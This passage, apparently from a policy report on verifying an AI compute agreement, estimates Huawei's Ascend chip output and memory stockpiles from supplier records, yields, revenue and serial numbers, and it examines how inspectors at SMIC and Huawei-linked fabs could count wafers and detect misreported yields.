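The full 2.9 million TSMC dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million memory stacks, or 10.4 million, which would be enough for only 1.3 million 910Cs. If 80 percent of packages work, that leaves 1.04 million chips. Huawei could not use the spare dies to make more until it found more memory.

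Huawei may have many spare dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that it could have finished 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 with enough memory, compared with the 805,000 they expected. If the foundries made the dies for those extra chips, Huawei ended the year with logic dies for about 370,000 chips that it could not complete. A count of finished chips would not include these dies, and Huawei could quickly turn them into working accelerators if it received compatible memory.

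Parts also have to be compatible. Samsung's memory stacks are mostly an older type that suits the 910C but not the newer 950DT, so inspectors would need to record the type of every part as well as its quantity. They would also need to visit Huawei's competitors because, on Epoch AI's assumption, other Chinese firms received about 2.6 million of the imported stacks.

### Subtracting what Huawei has used

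Suppliers' records give an upper limit on the stockpile, because Huawei cannot have stored more parts than its suppliers shipped. The limit is valid only if investigators know every supplier and intermediary. Patel, Nishball and Xie mention a rumor, which they could not verify, that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company.

To find out what remains, inspectors would subtract the parts in finished chips and the parts lost in failed packages. Epoch AI does this for the memory. It assumes that since late 2024 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and that 80 percent of packages worked:

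- Received: 13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks
- In working chips: (300,000 × 4) + (610,000 × 8) = 6.08 million
- Used, including failures: 6.08 million ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million
- Left at the start of 2026: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million
- Enough for: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 280,000 910Cs

Because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, modest changes in the assumptions alter it a great deal.

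| Changed assumption | Stacks left at start of 2026 | 910Cs they could make |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| China imported 10 million stacks | 0.4 million | 40,000 |
| Huawei received 70% of imports | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Huawei received 90% of imports | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
| 75% of packages worked | 2.3 million | 215,000 |
| 90% of packages worked | 3.6 million | 410,000 |

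Inspectors could largely determine the size of the imports from Samsung's records, but they would need Huawei's own records to learn how Chinese buyers divided the memory among themselves and how many packages failed.

Huawei could easily hide memory stacks by overstating how many chip packages fail. Epoch AI's calculation writes off about 1.5 million stacks as packaging losses. CSIS's industry sources put the packaging success rate for the 910C at roughly 75 percent, so a Huawei declaration of 75 percent would look plausible even if the true rate were 80. The false figure would hide about 500,000 stacks, enough for some 50,000 more 910Cs. Each 910C equals about 0.79 H100s, based on the computing power that Patel, Nishball and Xie give for Huawei's CloudMatrix system, so the hidden chips would equal about 40,000 H100s. That is four times the smallest amount that satellites can reliably detect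 at a single site. Inspectors could ask to count the memory in the failed packages, but Huawei may have thrown many of them away before any agreement began.

Wear creates a similar problem for chips already in use. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues count about 1.3 million Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025. If China reported that 5 percent of them had broken down, the count of working chips would fall by 65,000. Inspectors should follow the draft agreement and subtract only chips whose destruction they can confirm.

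### How much was left in late 2026

Epoch AI raises its estimate of Huawei's memory stockpile at the start of 2026 from enough for 280,000 910Cs to enough for 430,000, because it assumes that memory smuggled in 2025 replaced part of the stockpile that year. Those 430,000 chips would have about as much computing power as 340,000 H100s, more than a third of the output Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026. If Huawei uses this memory at an even pace and finishes it by the end of the year, as Epoch AI expects, enough for roughly 100,000 chips would be left at the start of October.

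The forecast that the stockpile would run out is weak evidence, because Epoch AI did not observe the stockpile shrinking and based its figure partly on a speculative estimate of smuggling. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and the TSMC dies by about June 2026. Huawei and Beijing have at least behaved as if memory were scarce. Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM, and Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its memory controls but did not ask for more access to TSMC. However, China would also have reason to ask for more memory if it had a secret reserve.

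If the stockpile runs out, an opening inventory would list few unused foreign parts, and the older Ascends would be in servers or scrapped. Samsung's and TSMC's records would still limit how many of those older chips China could claim to have made, lost or kept, but they would set no limit on new Ascends built with Chinese logic dies and memory.

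## Estimating Huawei's output from outside

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outsiders have estimated the total from interviews, market surveys and models of its supply chain, and their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000. Some of the spread arises because some estimates count logic dies and others count finished packages. But analysts also disagree by a factor of two about how many chips of a single model, the 910C, Huawei finished that year.

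### What the published figures count

The lowest figure comes from the US government. On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing (*Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025) that "Huawei Ascend chip production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascends that year. Kessler's figure is an upper limit on capacity, not a count of shipments. The quote doesn't define "chip" or make clear whether capacity included the TSMC dies that Huawei had in storage.

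If it did not, 200,000 might be the number Huawei could make from SMIC's dies alone. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis took it as an estimate of total output and called it far too low. Another possible origin is Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. It said that Huawei had told customers it could sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, and that the company was keeping about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly for state-linked projects. The match with Kessler's number may be a coincidence.

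Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI also puts 2025 at about 800,000, and IDC data reported in Khaleej Times put it at 812,000. Epoch AI gets much of its memory data from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. IDC's count is probably more independent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000, which it called "very aggressive" and double the highest public estimates, but that assumption now looks ordinary.

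| Source | Published | Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 at most | "Production capacity", unit undefined |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2024 | 507,000 | Finished chips |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished chips |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies, including inventory |
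| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | September 2025 | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including inventory |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | 2026 | 2025 | 812,000 | Shipments |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million | Finished chips |

Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 is about twice the output in the plan that Bloomberg's sources described. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million looks similar only because it counts dies. The plan was for 600,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies, for a total of 700,000 finished chips. Epoch AI's forecast would require 3 million dies. One reason for the gap is that the plan did not include the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's forecast.

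The same arithmetic brings the 2025 totals closer together. Bloomberg's sources said that 600,000 910Cs would be roughly double the 2025 level, so Huawei would have made about 300,000 that year, using 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies went into 910Bs, which have one die each, the total would be 700,000 chips, not far below SemiAnalysis's 805,000. But SemiAnalysis counts more than twice as many 910Cs, so its total would require about 1.46 million working dies, compared with at most 1 million according to Bloomberg's sources. Bloomberg's totals also combine dies in inventory with Huawei's internal yield forecasts, so they are not a direct measure of one year's production.

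Newer evidence suggests that Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million chips for 2026 may be somewhat high. The forecast includes about 320,000 950DTs, but World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年* reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expects mass production of the 950DT to begin only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without any 950DTs, the forecast drops to 1.18 million. IDC counted 572,000 chips in the first half of the year, and a second half at the same pace would bring the total to 1.14 million. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to supply more than half of 2.12 million high-end Chinese accelerators, or at least 1.06 million. However, Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million.

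Estimates for the other Chinese designers are even less settled. DIGITIMES forecasts a 136 percent increase in high-end accelerator shipments, which implies that all Chinese vendors together shipped about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators of every grade that year, so counting only high-end chips excludes almost half. Cambricon's target of about 500,000 accelerators for 2026 includes up to 300,000 of its Siyuan 590 and 690 chips, according to TrendForce. IDC's estimate of Cambricon's market share for the first half, 5 percent, works out to only about 100,000 accelerators.

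### Counting logic dies

One way to estimate output is to begin with the wafers that a fab starts each month:

chips per year = monthly wafer starts × 12 × share for AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging success rate ÷ dies per chip

A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 143 whole dies of 400 mm², the approximate size of the Ascend 950's. Engineers often use the Poisson formula to estimate how many of them work:

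yield = exp(−area × defect density)

The area is in square centimeters, and the defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Their product is the average number of fatal defects on a die. If defects land independently, the formula gives the probability that a die has none.

If SMIC started 10,000 wafers a month for the 950, they would hold about 17.2 million dies a year. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 67 percent of the dies would work, enough for about 5.75 million two-die chips before packaging losses. At 0.3 defects per square centimeter, 30 percent would work, enough for 2.6 million. The table also covers the 910C, whose dies are 665 mm², so only about 80 fit on a wafer.

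| Defects per cm² | Yield at 400 mm² | 950s per year | Yield at 665 mm² | 910Cs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 5.75 million | 51% | 2.5 million |
| 0.26 | 35% | 3.0 million | 18% | 850,000 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.6 million | 14% | 650,000 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.2 million | 4% | 170,000 |

Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without defects than the formula predicts. Designers can also include spare circuits so that a die with a defect still works. For both reasons, the formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies.

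Few outsiders have given a figure for SMIC's yield. The table's 0.26 defects per square centimeter comes from an example in which Epoch AI assumes that a phone die yields 70 percent. Bloomberg's figure of about 20 percent for Cambricon's largest dies would mean 0.24 defects per square centimeter if those dies are as large as the 910C's. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. If they mean a million a year, at least 26 percent of the 910C-sized dies would have to work, which corresponds to about 0.2 defects per square centimeter. Gulf News reports only that insiders find the yields underwhelming.

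These clues cluster between 0.2 and 0.26, which would put the 950's yield at roughly 35 to 45 percent. But they mostly concern SMIC's N+2 process, and the 950 uses the newer N+3. N+3's yield could be considerably worse, and none of these sources gives a separate figure for it.

SMIC's capacity is just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that it could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) describes a goal of raising 7nm and 5nm output fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000. The same article gives a 2025 range of 30,000 to 50,000, but that includes everything at 22nm and below. Huawei is also adding its own fabs, which Patel and colleagues think could together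 exceed SMIC's output, so a count of SMIC's output alone might miss much of the total.

They write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies a month. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers would yield only 1.6 million working dies even if none were defective. They probably meant millions a year.

Phone processors take a large share of the same capacity. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin chips since 2023. A wafer holds about 460 dies of 137 mm², the size of one recent Kirin, and about 320 would work at Epoch AI's assumed yield. Huawei would have needed roughly 310,000 wafers, or an average of more than 8,000 a month since the phones returned to the market in August 2023. The estimate is rough because die sizes vary and Huawei had some older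 Kirins in storage.

On the same assumptions, with 80 percent of packages working, the 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast would take about 4,400 wafers a month. The 430,000 910Cs would take another 6,300 if SMIC made all of their dies, though some probably came from TSMC. Adding the phone chips brings the total to about 19,000. That is nearly all of the available capacity if capacity is 20,000 wafers a month, but less than a third if it is 60,000. SemiAnalysis's view that logic no longer limits Ascend production therefore depends heavily on its capacity estimate.

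The delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip adds another error. JPMorgan analysts, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months at TSMC for a similar process. Most chips Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore began as wafers between spring 2025 and spring 2026. An analyst who multiplied SMIC's monthly capacity at the end of 2026 by twelve would overstate that year's output even with the right yield.

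### Counting memory

Epoch AI starts from memory instead, because it expects the supply of HBM to run out before the supply of logic dies. Its estimate for the part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese HBM begins with SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate CXMT reaches in December and allows five months to turn a memory wafer into a finished chip. These two adjustments reduce its estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Working backward from its published figures gives approximately these steps:

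- 30,000 wafers a month for a full year: 360,000 wafers
- After the adjustments for timing: about 90,000
- Huawei's assumed 75 percent share: about 67,500
- XMC's output, assumed to be a tenth of CXMT's and to go entirely to Huawei: about 9,000
- Total for Huawei: about 76,500 wafers, enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs

This comes to about three chips per memory wafer. Each chip needs four stacks of eight memory dies, so only about 100 dies from an average wafer end up in working Ascends.

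The estimate is very sensitive to how CXMT allocates its wafers. Epoch AI calculates that HBM takes 8.6 percent of CXMT's memory wafers in 2026. If CXMT moved one more percentage point to HBM for a full year, Huawei could make roughly 100,000 more 950DTs. Outsiders could easily miss a change that small in a company that makes mostly ordinary memory. Huawei's share is also an assumption. The estimate would be about 200,000 chips at a 60 percent share and about 280,000 at 90 percent.

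Patel and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar total, but their estimate is for the 910C, which uses eight stacks, while Epoch AI's is for the 950DT, which uses four. In September 2025 they expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. With Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share, and 80 percent of packages working, 2 million stacks would be enough for 300,000 950DTs, a quarter more than Epoch AI's figure.

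Both models leave out chips that don't use HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned slower memory as an alternative but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. They predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. The same month, Huawei unveiled the Ascend 950 series, including the 950PR, a version designed for prefill, the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. Slow memory is less of a handicap at that stage. Tom's Hardware reports a production target of about 750,000 and says that demand raised the chip's price by about 20 percent.

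Epoch AI uses that target as its estimate for the 950PR, so the largest part of its forecast is a reported company plan rather than a calculation from factory capacity. If Huawei missed the target by a third, the total would fall by 250,000 chips, more than all the 950DTs that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese HBM. The agreement with the Wall Street Journal's figure of 1.5 million is also weaker evidence for the forecast if both numbers came from Huawei's planning.

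Tracking the 950PR's memory would not help much. Epoch AI thinks the memory resembles LPDDR, the type used in phones, and probably comes from CXMT. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 of these chips need 96 million gigabytes, as much as 8 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. That is a small fraction of the phones sold in China every year, so an outside estimate of CXMT's LPDDR output could not show how much went to Huawei.

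### Sales, deployments and electricity

Revenue gives a rough check on the totals. Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That works out to about $9,200 per chip if Huawei sold the 812,000 chips that IDC counted, or $37,500 per chip if it sold Kessler's 200,000. The higher price is almost as much as the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300, so Kessler's figure is implausible as a count of everything Huawei sold.

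The same method is less decisive for 2026, when Huawei expects $12 billion from orders it has already received. That would cover 1.3 million chips at $9,200 each, but only 1.1 million if the price were 20 percent higher. An average price of $8,000 would match Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. Huawei could have sold that many if the 950PR is much cheaper than the 910C, but prices were rising during the year, and the Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent. Chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud may not appear in the revenue.

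Announced deployments give a minimum for Huawei's output. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" (tightly linked clusters) of 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 chips, like the CloudMatrix 384, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei had made 610,000 by the end of 2025 and would make 430,000 more in 2026, so the announcement accounts for less than half of the estimated total. The rest could be in ordinary servers or in storage, or Epoch AI's estimate could be too high. Planned deployments are weaker evidence because the chips may not have been made yet. If Eric Xu's schedule is right, many of the 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek wants for Inner Mongolia will arrive in 2027.

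Analysts can't distinguish Huawei's chips from others by their electricity use. If each Ascend draws one kilowatt, including its share of servers and cooling, 1.5 million would draw 1.5 gigawatts. But Nvidia chips often sit in the same data centers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to computing equal to 4.6 million H100s and will have 8.8 million in 2027. About 65 percent of the 2027 capacity would run on US-designed chips. To estimate Huawei's part of total power use, analysts would have to subtract the foreign chips' part, which is larger and also uncertain.

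Demand for computing is another possible check. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China's AI workloads need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The day before, a colleague of the author's had published a count of chips and rented foreign capacity that came to 2.7 million. The match is encouraging, but the author already knew the supply count when estimating demand, and admits that the demand estimate involved more guesswork. Neither total shows how much of the computing power comes from Huawei's chips.

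### The German tank problem

Serial numbers could in principle give a much better estimate than any of these methods. During the Second World War, Allied economists collected the serial numbers on captured German tanks and their parts. If a factory numbers its tanks from 1 to N, and analysts see k of them at random with a highest number of m, they can estimate N as:

N ≈ m + m/k − 1

The estimate adds the average gap between the observed serial numbers to m, the highest number in the sample, because the last tank produced is likely to be about one gap beyond it. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie described the wartime work in 1947, and German records later showed that the estimates of monthly production had been close.

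| Month | Serial-number estimate | Conventional intelligence estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

If Huawei numbered a year's Ascends in order, a small sample would be enough to estimate the total. Suppose analysts obtained 20 chips at random and the highest number was 760,000. The formula would give an estimate of about 798,000, with a typical error of around 38,000, or 5 percent. Analysts could buy them on the open market for less than $200,000 at the average price above. A random sample would be hard to get, though, because 20 chips from one reseller might come from a single batch.

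Huawei could easily defeat this method by assigning serial numbers at random. If it drew them from all the 12-digit numbers, the highest number in a sample would be close to a trillion however many chips existed, and the formula would estimate the size of the number range, not the number of chips. The German factories left their sequences largely intact because they didn't expect anyone to analyze them. Huawei has reason to expect it, since the technique is now a textbook example. An inspector could still check whether a particular chip appears in a declared register, because that only requires each number to be unique.

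### How wide the range remains

Comparing the estimates in H100-equivalents reduces confusion about units. For 2025, Bloomberg's 1 million dies would be about 390,000 H100-equivalents if each die has half the computing power of a 910C, and SemiAnalysis's mix would be about 575,000. The cases for 2026 are further apart.

| Case for 2026 | Finished chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Plan reported in Gulf News, September 2025 | 700,000 | 630,000 |
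| IDC's first-half shipments, repeated | 1.14 million | 670,000 |
| Epoch AI's forecast without the 950DT | 1.18 million | 720,000 |
| Epoch AI's median forecast | 1.5 million | 880,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations' aggressive assumption | 2 million | 1.2 million |

The second and last rows use the average performance in Epoch AI's forecast, because neither source gives a mix of chip models. Epoch AI states that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's computing output. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if Nvidia produces the 23 million that Epoch AI expects.

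Sales evidence and the 950DT's late start make the lower half of this range more likely, but anything from about 600,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents seems defensible for 2026. The difference could fill 60 data centers of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect, while a halt with the draft's ceiling could tolerate only about 80 missing H100-equivalents.

The range is likely to widen if Chinese production grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only domestic HBM. Its much rougher scenario for 2030 has Chinese memory makers starting 2 million wafers a month and using 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. The gap of 6 million between those figures is almost seven times Huawei's expected output for 2026.

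## What inspectors could count at SMIC and Huawei's fabs

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on a campus in Shanghai. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023) names two fabs there: SN1, which made 14nm chips, and SN2, where SMIC did its research and had begun 7nm production. Huawei's chips have since moved to the newer N+3 process, so inspectors would first have to establish which buildings run it.

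Huawei's own plants are harder to list. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) trace a network of companies that they believe Huawei controls. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, more than all but three companies in the world. They place PXW, which makes advanced logic, and the memory maker SwaySure in or around this network. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats a claim that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes another, a state-backed memory plant that Huawei and SwaySure are reportedly building in Shenzhen. As long as Huawei disputes who owns these plants, a treaty would do better to list fabs by address than by owner.

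Inspectors may need to check toolmakers too. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). SemiAnalysis believes the $2.8 billion SiCarrier raised is paying for fabs that Huawei's employees will staff.

Memory passes through several companies. CXMT has its main plant in Hefei and is expanding in Beijing and Shanghai, where it is also setting up HBM packaging subsidiaries. The packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to drill and stack CXMT's memory wafers, so inspectors who watched only CXMT would lose track of some memory before it became a finished stack.

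### A boundary that follows the wafers

An automated overhead track carries wafers across a bridge between two of SMIC's fabs. Patel and colleagues argue that the two buildings are therefore, in practice, one fab with a continuous cleanroom, but US export rules treat them as two. One building works on advanced logic for AI chips and is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted buyers. The other is free to import tools that can serve both old and new processes, because it officially makes only older kinds of chip.

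Patel and colleagues infer that the buildings share more than the companies admit, but they offer no direct evidence. CSIS heard conflicting accounts of similar practices. One industry source called the diversion of materials and spare parts to restricted Chinese fabs "rampant", while others said rumors that whole machines were diverted were entirely false. The possibility of a transfer is enough to make a count unreliable, so a treaty would not need to settle this dispute.

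If inspectors monitored only the restricted building, SMIC could start 1,000 wafers next door, send them across for the most difficult layers and bring them back for finishing. Inspectors who counted blank wafers at the monitored building's entrance and finished wafers at its exit would record none of them. An electronic reader on the bridge between the buildings could log every wafer that crosses in either direction, but SMIC could move wafers by truck instead. Putting both buildings inside one boundary and checking everything that crosses it would be safer.

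The bridge is an unusually clear example of a common arrangement. Pengjin High-Tech, a startup that was not on the Entity List in 2024, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, which was on the list. Another unlisted company, Pensun, had a new fab next to SMIC in Shenzhen. Patel and colleagues conclude that export officials should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. If inspectors adopted that rule, they would have to cover every site with machines capable of 7nm work, including plants whose operators claim to make nothing more advanced than 28nm chips. That would add many factories with no role in AI, whose operators would have their own secrets to protect.

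### Phones and AI chips on the same lines

Even if the inspection boundary covered every relevant fab, most of the chips made inside it would be for phones. The same machines make phone and AI chips, and CSIS's sources say that fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment when they move from 14nm to 7nm. Patel and colleagues explain that phone processors have been the better business for SMIC because small dies yield better, but they warn that the split of capacity between phone and AI chips can change quickly.

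Moving just 1,000 wafers a month from phone chips to the Ascend 950 would produce about 275,000 more AI chips a year, if 40 percent of dies and 80 percent of packages worked. The total number of wafers would stay the same.

Phone sales offer a partial check on how many phone-processor wafers SMIC declares. Huawei shipped almost 47 million phones in 2025, according to IDC figures in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. At about 320 working processors per wafer, those phones would need around 147,000 wafers. If SMIC declared many more, inspectors could ask where the processors went. But SMIC could hide wafers for about 170,000 Ascends within a 5 percent error in this estimate, so inspectors need a way to identify the design on each wafer.

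### Following a wafer through the factory

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes inspections to confirm that a fab makes only authorized designs or keeps its chip output below a set limit. Either rule would require inspectors to follow wafers through the plant, and in nearly every place where they could count something, they would also see a trade secret.

Inspectors would start by counting blank wafers. Each normally has an identification mark near its edge, which a camera could read as the wafer enters the line. The total would reveal how busy SMIC is, which competitors and customers would value knowing. Inspectors could instead count the sealed carriers, which hold up to 25 wafers each, and open a few at random, although partly filled carriers would make the count less exact.

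Inspectors could tell which chips a wafer will hold from its photomasks, the glass plates carrying the patterns for each layer that a lithography machine projects onto the silicon. They could record which set of masks is used on each wafer, but anyone who examined a full set closely could copy the chip. Die size reveals much less about the design. A lithography machine can print about 858 mm² at a time, enough for two Ascend 950 dies or up to six phone processors. Inspectors could therefore check the layout at low resolution, seal the mask's case with a numbered tag and log each use. They would also have to watch the mask shop, since the fab could use an untagged duplicate set. Huawei could still disguise an AI design by dividing it into dies the size of a phone chip, in which case inspectors would need to look at the circuits.

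Fab software records where every batch of wafers is and which step comes next. A 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), so 10,000 wafers should leave a record of at least 800,000 passes through the machines. The full records would also expose SMIC's process recipe, probably its most valuable secret, so inspectors could accept a shorter version with only the batch number, time, location and number of wafers. SMIC could also give them a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's full records, which would disclose nothing by itself but would no longer match if anyone later changed the records. Inspectors could then check the full records for a few batches against footage from their own cameras.

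Finished wafers go to electrical testing, where needles touch each die and a computer marks it as good or bad. Detailed results would show which circuits fail and why, and this information could help a rival improve its own process or find weaknesses in Huawei's design. A simple map of good and bad dies would be enough for a count. Inspectors would still learn the yield, because they could calculate it from how many wafers went in and how many good dies came out.

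Loose dies are easier to divert than whole wafers, so inspectors should seal the wafers before they travel to the dicing plant. They should then match each seal on arrival and count the trays of dies that come out. Inspectors would learn the die's dimensions from the trays, but anyone who buys and opens an Ascend can measure those. If the packaging company objected to inspectors near its cutting equipment, the inspectors could count whole wafers at the entrance to the cutting area and loose dies at the exit.

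Inspectors could count or weigh the rejected dies, keep them in a locked room and watch them being destroyed. An engineer could study the chip's structure from the scrap, so inspectors would need to hold the dies without being allowed to take samples away. Crushing the dies in front of both sides would protect the design and prevent anyone from using them later.

Inspectors at the packaging plant would count deliveries of memory stacks, because each 950DT needs four. These counts would reveal how much memory CXMT sells to Huawei and how many packages fail. Inspectors could keep CXMT's other customers out of the records by counting only the stacks that enter the AI packaging line and those that leave it as scrap, but then they couldn't check on stacks that never reached the line.

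Each finished package should then receive a permanent serial number linked to the wafers that supplied its dies. A number printed on the lid is easy to transfer, so the manufacturer should also write it into one-time fuses on the chip. Making the serial numbers random would keep buyers from using them to estimate Huawei's total output, the way Allied economists estimated German tank production.

Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050, uses what Huawei calls LogicFolding, which arranges circuits in stacked layers. If Huawei later used this method for Ascends and bonded whole wafers together, two wafers would enter the process and one would leave. Inspectors would have to record the bonding step, or half of the wafers would appear to be missing.

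### What a false yield would hide

SMIC could declare every wafer and still hide chips by reporting working dies as defective. The table shows a case in which SMIC declares a 40 percent yield on 10,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies when the true yield is 50 percent.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dies on those wafers | 1,430,000 | 1,430,000 |
| Good dies | 572,000 | 715,000 |
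| Defective dies | 858,000 | 715,000 |

The difference is 143,000 good dies, enough for about 71,500 chips, or 36,000 H100-equivalents, before packaging losses. Making the 950s in Epoch AI's forecast would take 4,400 wafers a month, and at that volume the same lie would hide about 190,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Declaring 40 percent would not look suspicious, because it is in the middle of the range that outside evidence suggests.

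If SMIC understated its yield by 10 percentage points, inspectors could catch the lie by choosing 20 wafers at random and watching SMIC test every die. If yield typically varied by 8 points from one wafer to the next, the average for those 20 wafers would have an error of only about 1.8 points. By understating yield by one point, SMIC could still hide 3,600 H100-equivalents per 10,000 wafers, and inspectors would need to watch tests of about 250 wafers to have a reasonable chance of noticing.

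SMIC could also cheat during the test itself, because its engineers choose the standards a die must meet and could set them so high that good dies fail. Keeping the scrap in inspectors' custody would deal with this. In the example, one in six rejected dies would work. If SMIC left the good dies in the scrap room to retrieve later, inspectors who retested 20 rejects at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

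An Ascend 950 die at the full thickness of a standard wafer weighs about 0.7 grams, so the declared scrap should weigh around 620 kilograms. If SMIC had already removed the good dies, the scrap would weigh about 100 kilograms less. SMIC could make up the weight with other silicon, but inspectors could check for this by comparing a sample with known Ascend dies.

Inspectors could also test the declaration by counting memory at CXMT. Turning the hidden dies into 71,500 950DTs would take 286,000 HBM stacks. If CXMT's records showed that it had shipped Huawei more stacks than the declared chips required, inspectors would know something was wrong even if SMIC's books balanced. This check would work much less well for the 950PR, because CXMT could plausibly claim that the chip's memory had gone to phone makers.

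These checks would make it hard for a fab to keep misreporting its yield by a large amount. But the draft agreement could tolerate only about 80 H100-equivalents, which is the output of about five wafers. Sampling cannot find an error that small, so inspectors would have to account for every die, and even then an honest mistake might leave five wafers missing from the count.

### Looking for an undeclared fab

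An undeclared fab would avoid all of these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could hide one at present, but they are referring to plants that make frontier chips in quantity. A far smaller production line could supply enough Ascend chips to exceed a low training limit.

A rough calculation suggests that a hidden production line could be small. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that one of ASML's immersion scanners, the lithography machines SMIC uses for its finest features, can make up to 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. If repeated exposures doubled the 80 lithography steps to 160, one scanner could process 15,000 wafers a year. Even at a third of that rate, it would process 5,000 wafers, enough for about 114,000 Ascend 950s, or 58,000 H100-equivalents. The line would also need etching, deposition, cleaning and measuring equipment, a source of memory and a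 packaging plant, which would make it complicated but not necessarily enormous.

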